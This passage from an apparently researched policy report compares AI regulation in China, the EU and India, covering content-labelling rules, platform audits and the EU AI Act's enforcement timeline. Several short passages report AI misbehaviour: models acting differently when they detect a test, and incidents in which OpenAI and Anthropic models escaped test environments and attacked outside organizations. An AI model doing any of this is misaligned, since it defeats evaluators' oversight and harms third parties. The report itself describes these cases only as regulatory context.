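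The ban helped the region's air. The ministry reported that PM2.5 was 41.2% lower in November than a year earlier. But the resulting gas shortage worsened pollution across large parts of southern China, far outside the 28 cities the order covered, according to the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *Natural gas shortage jeopardized China's clean air goals*.

Officials learned from the episode in some places but not others. In early 2018, Hebei's planners said they would not require any more households to switch that year, while the ministry wanted another 4 million across the north to do so. The province had no formal veto, but the ministry had to negotiate with it. The following November, families in a district of Taiyuan, in Shanxi province, lost their heating under a local coal ban that state media called "improper" (Radio Free Asia's *China Backtracks on Local Coal Ban*).

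### What carries over to AI rules

The central government got more honest reports once local officials no longer controlled the readings, and for PM10 this did not require new instruments. The CAC could similarly test chatbots itself by sending questions to the public version of every filed service each week, without warning, and comparing the answers with the companies' self-assessments. Provincial offices already test models with questions before release, but they belong to governments that want more filings.

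The river study suggests that if the CAC asked mostly about politics in such a programme, companies would improve their models' answers on politics and might do nothing about the models' help with hacking. To prevent this, officials would have to vary their questions widely and keep them secret.

Other methods transfer badly to AI. If many companies reported scores just above the 90% pass mark for acceptable answers, that would be weaker evidence of fraud than a break in air readings. A developer can keep adjusting a model until it scores 91%, but a mayor can't control the wind, which affects air readings. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas measuring air doesn't change it.

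A larger difference is that pollution is physical and continuous, so a monitor can measure it every hour, while many AI duties are procedural. If a company fails to report a serious incident as required, there is no equivalent of a satellite reading to reveal the omission. Rules against rare disasters are even harder to judge, because several years without a disaster could be due to the rule or to luck.

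The heating order has a close parallel in AI policy. Officials counted how many homes had been converted when they should have checked whether those homes were warm, much as districts now count filed models. But a family knows within hours that its heating has failed, while chatbot users cannot tell whether anyone tested the chatbot for dangerous abilities. A mistaken AI rule would therefore probably take longer to discover, though it may be easier to undo than the scrapping of a stove, since an app store can restore an app in a day. Labels on AI-generated content are one of the few measures the public can check, because anyone can post a generated image and look for the label.

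## Labels on AI-generated content in China, the EU and India

China, the EU and India all require companies to mark AI-generated content, so labelling rules allow a more direct comparison of centralized and pluralistic rule-making than any other AI rules. The marks take two forms. A *visible label* is something people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. A *machine-readable mark* is information that software can find in the file. It may be in the metadata, which also records details such as the file's date, or in the picture or sound itself as an invisible watermark. Platforms can read these marks and add their own visible labels.

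### Who has to label a fake video

Suppose a student uses an AI service to make a realistic video of a bridge collapsing in a flood, and posts it on a large social media platform for fun. Each set of rules divides the work of warning viewers differently:

| | China | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | Must embed a mark and add a visible label | Must embed a mark | Must add a label and, where possible, a permanent mark |
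| Student | Must declare that the video is AI-generated | Has no duty, because the use is private | Must answer the platform's question about AI |
| Platform | Must look for marks and other traces of AI, and add a label | Should consider labels as one way to reduce risks | Must check the student's answer and add a label |

China has the longest list of duties. The CAC's 2025 Measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require AI services to embed a mark in every file with the company's name or code and a reference number. Services must also add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. Customers may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. App stores must check an AI app's labelling before listing it.

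Chinese platforms must label a video according to how sure they are that it is AI-generated. If the file contains a mark identifying it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If there is no mark but the uploader has declared the use of AI, the platform must warn that the video may be AI-generated. If the platform has only detected traces of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI content.

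The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard numbered GB 45438-2025, specifies how the labels must look and sound. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* summarizes some of its requirements, most of which an inspector could check with simple measurements. The text of a label on an image must measure at least 5% of the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side has 1,080. A spoken label must run at 120–160 words a minute, and a company can instead use a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

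In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to embed machine-readable marks in its output. People and organizations that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidelines define "existing" broadly enough to include an imaginary bridge, as long as such a bridge could plausibly exist. Article 50 also covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

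Article 50 does not oblige social media platforms to label what their users post, but the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or public health. The law lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure, so a platform that reduced the risk some other way might still comply.

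India's rules put most of the burden on large platforms. Before publishing a post, these platforms must ask the user whether it is synthetic and use technical tools to verify the answer, BestMediaInfo reported. The rules cover audio, images and video but not text on its own.

### When the rules arrived

| | China's 2025 Measures | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | India's 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
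| First public draft | September 2024 | 21 April 2021 | 22 October 2025 |
| Legal force | 1 September 2025 | Act in force 1 August 2024; duty applied from 2 August 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| First known enforcement | 25 November 2025 | None known | None known |
| First independent measurement | Spot checks in February 2026, without a rate | August and September 2026, of platforms' labels rather than legal compliance | None known |

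China's labelling rules took a little under a year to go from draft to force, while the EU's took more than five years. But the 2025 Measures were China's fourth attempt at labelling. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces the duty back to 2019 government rules on online audio and video. From 1 January 2020, anyone who used deep learning or virtual reality to make unreal audio or video had to label it prominently, though the rules did not explain what "prominently" meant.

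From March 2022, platforms that recommend content had to add missing labels to synthetic material. The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 extended labelling to text and images and separated visible labels from embedded marks. No binding standard specified how to make both until September 2025, five years and eight months after the first labelling duty. This time, the CAC published the draft Measures and the draft standard for comment together, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted.

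The EU's labeling duty began to apply five years and three months after the 2021 proposal. That proposal required people to disclose deepfakes. Negotiators added the requirement for machine-readable marks later, so that part took less time. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, a short extension compared with the Act's other postponed deadlines. The details are in a code of practice, whose second draft proposed common icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" content. OCPL found that the code discusses detection errors but sets no numerical limits for them.

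So a detailed labelling rule took between five and six years in both places. China's early start gave it a binding but vague duty throughout that time. Nobody seems to have measured whether that duty led to more labels before 2025. Large companies reacted quickly once the requirements were specific. The law firm Linklaters reported in the week the Measures took effect that Tencent, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), RedNote, Weibo and DeepSeek had already acted.

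### India's ten days

India shows how fast a democracy can move when a ministry can amend rules without a new vote in parliament. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft amendments to the country's IT Rules on 22 October 2025 and gave the public 15 days to comment, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* dates the final text to 10 February 2026. The amendments took effect ten days later, 121 days after the draft was published. China's generative AI rules took five days longer to go from draft to effect.

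India's rules took effect before the government had finished correcting them and before officials expected the labels to work. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its *Corrigenda* (2026), a list of corrections. One of them fixed a reference that cited India's code of criminal procedure but left out its penal code. The government also gave platforms extra time to integrate their labelling technology, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*, although it expected them to prove on request that their tools worked.

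The short consultation led India to drop its draft requirement that a label cover 10% of the picture. The final rules only require the label to be "prominent", as Singh (2026) reported in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. This gives companies more freedom in design but leaves inspectors without a number to check. China moved in the opposite direction, from an undefined "prominent" label to one with a minimum size.

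So far, there is no known count of labelled posts or independent audit to show whether platforms in India are complying. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, described the new duties to parliament in August 2026, along with a cut in the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three. Platforms that ignore the rules risk losing their legal protection from liability for what users post, a serious threat whose effect on labelling is unknown. Indian courts can also strike such rules down, as the Bombay High Court did in 2024 with an earlier amendment to the same IT Rules. India's system is therefore centralized when the ministry writes a rule but becomes more pluralistic once somebody challenges it.

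### What the CAC did to enforce labelling

The CAC began enforcing its Measures within three months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) dates the first known action, against a group of mobile apps, to 25 November 2025. In February 2026 the CAC announced a much larger action that penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of content (TechNode, 2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reports that this action covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. RedNote announced that it would limit the reach of AI content that creators had not labelled.

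In March the CAC told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools (Yicai Global, 2026). In April it turned to the companies that make the content. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that inspectors found three ByteDance products were not labelling AI-generated content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the image and video generator Jimeng, and Catbox, an app for AI characters. According to Reuters, the CAC summoned the operators, ordered corrections and penalized those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties.

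The ByteDance case counts somewhat against the earlier prediction that effective compliance would be best where a regulator deals directly with a few large companies. ByteDance is one of the largest, and the CAC was unlikely to overlook it, yet three of its products fell short almost eight months after the Measures took effect. However, the CAC did find the failures, and a regulator with hundreds of small companies to inspect might have missed them.

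Creators could previously publish a short video without declaring anything. A further order in May requires platforms to make them choose from a list that includes "AI-generated content", "fictional or dramatized content" and "no label required", according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The change will probably lead forgetful creators to label more videos, but dishonest ones can still pick "no label required".

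### Why the counts give no compliance rate

On the first anniversary of the Measures, Beijing's internet regulator announced the largest labelling figures yet. MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) reports that 68 large companies in the city had labelled 597 billion items at generation, and that platforms had labelled at least 800 million more during distribution.

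These numbers suggest that labelling at the source has become routine at large companies. A total of 597 billion items in a year is about 1.6 billion a day, which seems possible only if the count includes ordinary chatbot answers. Most of those never appear on social media, so the figures don't show that platforms labelled only one AI item in every 750. The regulator did not publish how many items should have had a label, so there is no compliance rate, as with the CAC's filings.

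The number of removals also doesn't show what share of unlabelled videos the CAC caught. Suppose all 543,000 items that the CAC removed by February were unlabelled AI videos. The CAC would have caught about 90% of such videos if users had posted 600,000, but 9% if they had posted six million. TechNode's report also lists fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures among the violations, so a missing label may not have been the main reason for every removal.

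Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL, and 543,000 is about 0.4% of that, which makes the lower rate more plausible. But nobody knows how many of those videos are AI-generated.

European figures have the same weakness. Platforms in the EU must report their moderation decisions to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) found 153 million reports about synthetic media in that database from September 2023 to April 2026. Platforms reported removing the content in about 130 million cases and labelling it in 1.4 million. Sekwenz notes that platforms may apply many labels they never report, and that a report in the synthetic media category does not prove that the platform removed the content because it was synthetic.

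### Unlabelled videos and wrongly labelled people

In February 2026, in the same week as the CAC's announcement, ChinaTalk described an abundance of unlabelled AI videos on Chinese platforms, including slightly distorted landscapes and real footage with artificial clouds. In early June, after the CAC had started another campaign, OCPL still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on RedNote and WeChat. Each account is based on what one person saw while looking for unlabelled videos, so the two accounts show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

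Some of the causes lie outside any one platform's control. Embedded marks often disappear when people share and re-upload a file. Clips from foreign video generators are popular in China but don't have to contain marks that Chinese platforms can read. Without a readable mark, a platform has to rely on the user's honesty, human reviewers or software that guesses from the content. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors recognized 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images with AI edits.

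Commercial interests also affect how hard companies try to label and police AI content. ByteDance's Jimeng gives free users videos with a visible watermark and sells watermark-free ones to subscribers, which the Measures allow under certain conditions. RedNote has gone further than the law requires in policing AI content because it markets itself as a place for human connection. It reported handling more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts. OCPL suspects that platforms that earn money from sheer traffic may be more tolerant.

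Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated, which hurts the people who made it. Users of RedNote and Weibo complained that the platforms had flagged their own writing as AI because it followed a popular template. Digital artists had their own work marked "may contain AI", and some began to livestream themselves drawing to prove they were human.

A platform can easily miss many AI-generated posts and wrongly label many human ones. RedNote receives more than nine million posts a day. If a tenth of them were AI-generated, and its software detected 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of human posts, it would miss 90,000 AI posts a day and wrongly label 162,000 human ones. If the CAC pressed RedNote to miss fewer AI posts, the platform would probably have to mislabel more human ones, unless it found better software.

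The Measures extend this trade-off nationwide because every platform must label content it merely suspects is AI-generated. They forbid improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but OCPL found only vague guidance, and no binding standard, on how accurately platforms must detect AI content. After nearly ten months, the CAC could still penalize a platform more easily for missing labels than for false ones. One would expect a central rule to spread errors this way, but without a count of false labels, the extent is unknown.

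### What audits of Western platforms found

Well before Article 50 applied, technology companies had promised to label AI content. The publication Indicator tested those promises by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

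Rijsbosch and colleagues, at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, ran a larger audit just after Article 50 began to apply. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five words about AI, such as "deepfake".

Three of them then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and judged which met the EU's definition of a deepfake. At least two people coded each post and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of which came from searches for the risk words. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a label from the platform's own labelling system. If the 43 were a random sample of such posts, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 48%.

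The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Some showed invented war footage, and others had an AI segment hidden in a longer compilation.

Labels were more common on less risky material. Across all the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the sample, 58% had either a platform label or another visible sign, such as a watermark. Posts from the AI-related searches were marked much more often than the rest, perhaps because creators who write "AI" in a caption also tend to declare it. Viewers could still miss a label, since only 60% of Instagram's labels in the full set of posts were directly visible and the others appeared only in the post's description.

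The experts counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts in which the experts found no clear signs. Either the platforms had evidence the experts could not see, or some of those labels were wrong.

In a separate test on 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded them and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Indicator with rates for three of the same platforms:

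| Platform | Indicator's 2026 test | September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The improvement on Instagram looks too large to be due to chance, but the two tests used different AI tools, which could explain part of it. The new legal duties may have helped by encouraging AI companies to embed marks. Platforms were also changing for their own reasons, and YouTube introduced a new detection system in May.

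Most of the remaining failures involved files that contained machine-readable marks. Fifteen of the 17 files had such marks, and the platforms missed 18 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files. All four platforms recognized content from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube missed the files from OpenAI's tools, and X missed the image from Meta's.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently embedded a mark showing that it had labelled the content. A video can therefore lose its label when someone saves it from one platform and shares it on another. OCPL describes the same weakness in China. China's Measures do require platforms to write their own information into the metadata of content they label, whereas EU election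 guidelines only recommend that labels remain when content is shared on the platform.

### What a fair comparison would need

Beijing's count of 597 billion labels and the 33% from the European audit can't be compared to show which system did better. The Chinese figure excludes unlabeled content. The European figure is a share of a small group of posts that experts chose from risky topics, and Rijsbosch and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance. Many who posted the deepfakes may have been private users with no duty to disclose them, and existing AI systems still had months to comply.

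China had a specific labelling duty in force eleven months before the EU and was enforcing it within 85 days, but unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find the following June. Western platforms labelled about a third of Indicator's posts under voluntary promises, without a specific law. It is not known whether Chinese platforms label a larger share of AI content than Western ones.

Researchers could find out by uploading the same files to Douyin, Weibo, RedNote and WeChat, and to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They should include videos that people made without AI, because neither Indicator nor Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often platforms wrongly label human work. They could test the effect of the law more cleanly by posting identical videos to Instagram and YouTube from Mumbai and Berlin, to see whether the same company labels more of them where the government requires it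 to.

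## The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

Labelling is a small part of the AI Act. The rest of the law allows a comparison of centralized and national enforcement within one legal system, because the AI Office in Brussels regulates the makers of general-purpose models while authorities in 27 countries oversee most other AI systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The same legislature passed both parts at the same time, so slow lawmaking can't explain why one was ready sooner.

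### From the proposal to the first duties

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament settles its position, with duties for "foundation models" |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
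| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply; countries must have named their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

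The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model, which can write both poems and malware, has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. Governments began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, but the Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, left most of the details to a later decision. Parliament then added specific duties for the makers of such models to its own version.

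In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, and the final text is a compromise. All these makers must document their models, summarize the training data and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

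A code of practice spells out these duties. Drafting began in September 2024, organized by the AI Office and led by independent experts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties applied. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will not accept, to let outside evaluators test their models, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mätzler notes that companies that don't sign must comply some other way.

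### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The high-risk duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no number. Companies were supposed to find the details in technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organizations. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. The law firm Cooley cites the missing standards as the main reason for the delay.

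Missing authorities made the problem worse. Some high-risk products need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and this depends on a chain of decisions:

1. A government names a "notifying authority".
2. That authority approves testing organizations, which then become "notified bodies".
3. A notified body assesses the company's product.

Many governments had not taken the first step. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* cites Hanane Taidi, head of an association of testing companies, as saying that the system could not fully function without these national structures.

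The two delays also made each other worse. A company that makes a face recognition system can often assess it in-house if it follows an approved standard, but if no such standard exists, it needs a notified body, which is an outside organization approved to do the testing. In August 2026 that company might have had neither a finished standard to follow nor an approved organization to test its system. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

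Meanwhile, companies and some governments pressed for a pause. Sweden's prime minister called for one in June 2025, and in early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Within days the Commission ruled out any pause, but in November it proposed one. It blamed slow implementation by member states and said companies needed time to adapt, according to Armangau.

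It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, also wanted a higher computing threshold for "systemic risk", and complained that the Commission's proposal left it out. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, which suggests that the missing standards were a real reason for delaying other duties, not just an excuse. But the package also contained relief that had little to do with standards, such as a weaker duty to train staff in AI and the extension of some small-business exemptions to companies with up to 749 employees.

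### The case for delay and the systems that may escape

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. These systems are used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The law delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

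The case for delay is strongest for small companies. Suppose a firm with twelve employees sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a standard, it would have to guess how much testing is enough, pay lawyers to defend the guess, and perhaps redo the work when the standard came out. A large competitor could afford this more easily. In much of the EU, companies would also have had to comply without a regulator to ask for guidance.

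But the EU had an option besides postponement, because the original Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. These would probably have been cruder than the standards and would have taken time to write, but they might have allowed a shorter delay. Postponing the rules for everyone also spared the governments that had missed their deadline, which gives them less reason to meet the next one.

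Consumer groups objected to the risks people would face in the meantime. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to the lender, but they don't require the software's maker to test it as the AI Act would.

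Some of these systems may never have to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the twelve-person firm sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the new duties. A competitor that launches a nearly identical product in January 2028 must meet all of them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

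The original Act also had this exemption, with a cut-off in August 2026, so the Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to release a product under the old rules. How many will benefit depends on how often they change their products. Most AI software changes constantly, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model would probably lose the exemption. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, or to describe a large change as a small one.

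### One office in Brussels

The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, fine their makers, demand documents and order changes, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Stan reports that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a formal request, wherever it has its headquarters.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers, dates the first requests to 24 August, but some accounts give 29 August. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (张颖, 2026), for example, says that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests on 29 August. However, they had already been sent and made public by 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported her confirmation. She said then that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits 24 August.

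The office asked some makers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of them had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all, a year after the duty to do so began to apply. Even formal compliance with the centralized half of the law was therefore patchy while the regulator could only make requests.

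In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to be more active.

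By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. In November, according to Uuk, it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

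On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the office had sent several rounds of questions but had not publicly fined anyone or restricted a model.

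Staffing may become the limit on enforcement, since the evaluation unit has 36 people. Checking companies' answers against the models themselves takes many more people than sending the questions, and the Omnibus has given the office more systems to supervise. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models.

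### Twenty-seven countries

National governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had entries on the Commission's list of single contact points, the offices that the Commission and other countries approach about the Act.

That number is misleading in both directions. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It also leaves out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had all named both required authorities by June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some of the gap was therefore due to slow paperwork between national governments and the Commission.

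The nine states that were ready by June make up a third of the members but only about a fifth of the EU's population. Italy was the only large country among them. Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers of its parliament, and Poland's had passed one chamber.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), the most recent mapping, dated 1 September 2026, catalogues 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and finds the arrangements still undefined only in Bulgaria and Iceland. The mapping sorts countries by the structure they have chosen, and includes some, such as Austria and Belgium, that had appointed no authorities by June. It therefore doesn't measure progress in appointments since June, or show how many authorities were able to open a case by the autumn. Uuk reports that member states shared experiences of market surveillance and banned practices at an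 EU meeting on 18 November, so at least some authorities were at work.

Denmark was early with some of the Act's rules and late with others. It passed a law in time for the 2025 deadline, and its Agency for Digital Government became a supervisor for the banned practices. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry. But when the transparency rules, including those on labelling, began to apply in August 2026, Denmark had nobody to supervise them. The government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

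| | AI Office, general-purpose models | Denmark, banned practices | Denmark, transparency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies | 2 August 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Supervisor in place with powers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 | None in August 2026 |
| First known action | 24 August 2026, requests for information | September 2026, first inspections finished | None known |

Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Danish industry was also unhappy because companies had to follow the rules while nobody could advise them on how. The ministry promised to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year that began in October. It is unclear whether parliament has since passed it.

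EU governments cannot legally block the Act once it is in force, but most needed a national law to give an authority the power to enforce it. A busy or dissolved parliament can delay that law without voting against it. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that fails to designate an authority, but these often take years, and the Commission has no power comparable to the Chinese Communist Party's control over local leaders' promotions.

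### Why one half was ready first

The AI Office acted 22 days after it gained its powers, while many national authorities did not exist a year after their deadline. The same law governs both, but several factors besides centralization contributed to the difference.

The AI Office had an easier job to start than the national authorities. It deals with a few dozen companies, which it could get to know during a year of informal talks. Virkkunen said some received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A national authority may have to find out which of thousands of employers, banks and schools use AI. Their actions also differ, since sending a list of questions is quicker than completing an inspection. Legislators gave the AI Office an extra year before it had to enforce anything.

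Comparing EU countries also suggests that concentrating supervision in one body does not by itself make governments faster. Of the eight countries that Cabas Arráiz classes as centralized, only Malta had named both authorities by June, compared with eight of the 18 classed as spreading the work over many bodies. Ireland gave the job to 15 existing bodies and was among the few states fully ready by September 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported.

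These numbers are small and the classification is debatable. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes Cyprus as centralized and the Dutch plan as decentralized, the reverse of the mapping. Swapping the two gives two of eight centralized countries against seven of 18 decentralized ones, which still shows no advantage for a single body. Giving new duties to regulators that already have staff and offices may be quicker than setting up a new one, however many regulators there are.

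The AI Office's main advantage was probably that it could start without waiting for anyone else to act. The Act gave the Commission its powers directly, whereas national authorities had to wait for separate decisions by the 27 member states. Similarly, the AI Office got a code of practice finished in a little over nine months, while the standards committees, which work by consensus among national members, had not delivered their standards after two and a half years. The committees had the larger task, since they must cover everything from exam software to medical devices, but they also had to satisfy many more people.

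EU legislators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and, according to Orrick, clarified its power to inspect remotely and on site. National authorities kept the lead in policing, border control, courts and finance, where specialized supervisors already existed.

### Which mistakes the EU caught in time

The earlier prediction was that systems with many vetoes should discover their mistakes early and correct them slowly. The AI Act partly fits this. The biggest gap in the 2021 proposal was its lack of rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators filled it before the law applied to anyone. If the EU had finished in 18 months, just before ChatGPT came out, the law would have hardly mentioned such models. But the timing was partly luck, and a quick law followed by a quick amendment might have worked as well.

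The EU also noticed that the high-risk timetable would not work, and its correction entered into force six days before the duties would have applied. China's ministry withdrew its ban on coal heating much faster, but only after families had lost their heat. No company in the EU had to comply with a rule it could not understand, but some had already spent money preparing for the original date, and all had to plan for two possible deadlines until the summer.

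Here too, moving faster meant less scrutiny. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Armangau that the Omnibus bypassed the impact assessments and consultations that usually precede EU legislation. Parliament and the Council still checked the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip registration if they decided for themselves that a system in a high-risk area was exempt. The legislators refused, Cooley reports, so these companies must still register, in a simpler form. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias. The Commission had also proposed that the rules start to apply once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixes the dates, so another late standard will not postpone the duties unless legislators agree to a second delay.

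The same law banned "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes and which the original Act had not prohibited. Around the turn of 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualized images of women and children on a large scale. The Commission's November proposal did not contain a ban, but Parliament and the Council added one. It covers AI made to create fake nudes, as well as systems that can foreseeably be made to do so and lack adequate safeguards. It also covers child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026, with no exemption for older systems. The long legislative process had not dealt with this problem, and people were harmed before the law changed. Still, the EU went from scandal to binding ban in under a year, partly because a suitable bill was already before Parliament.

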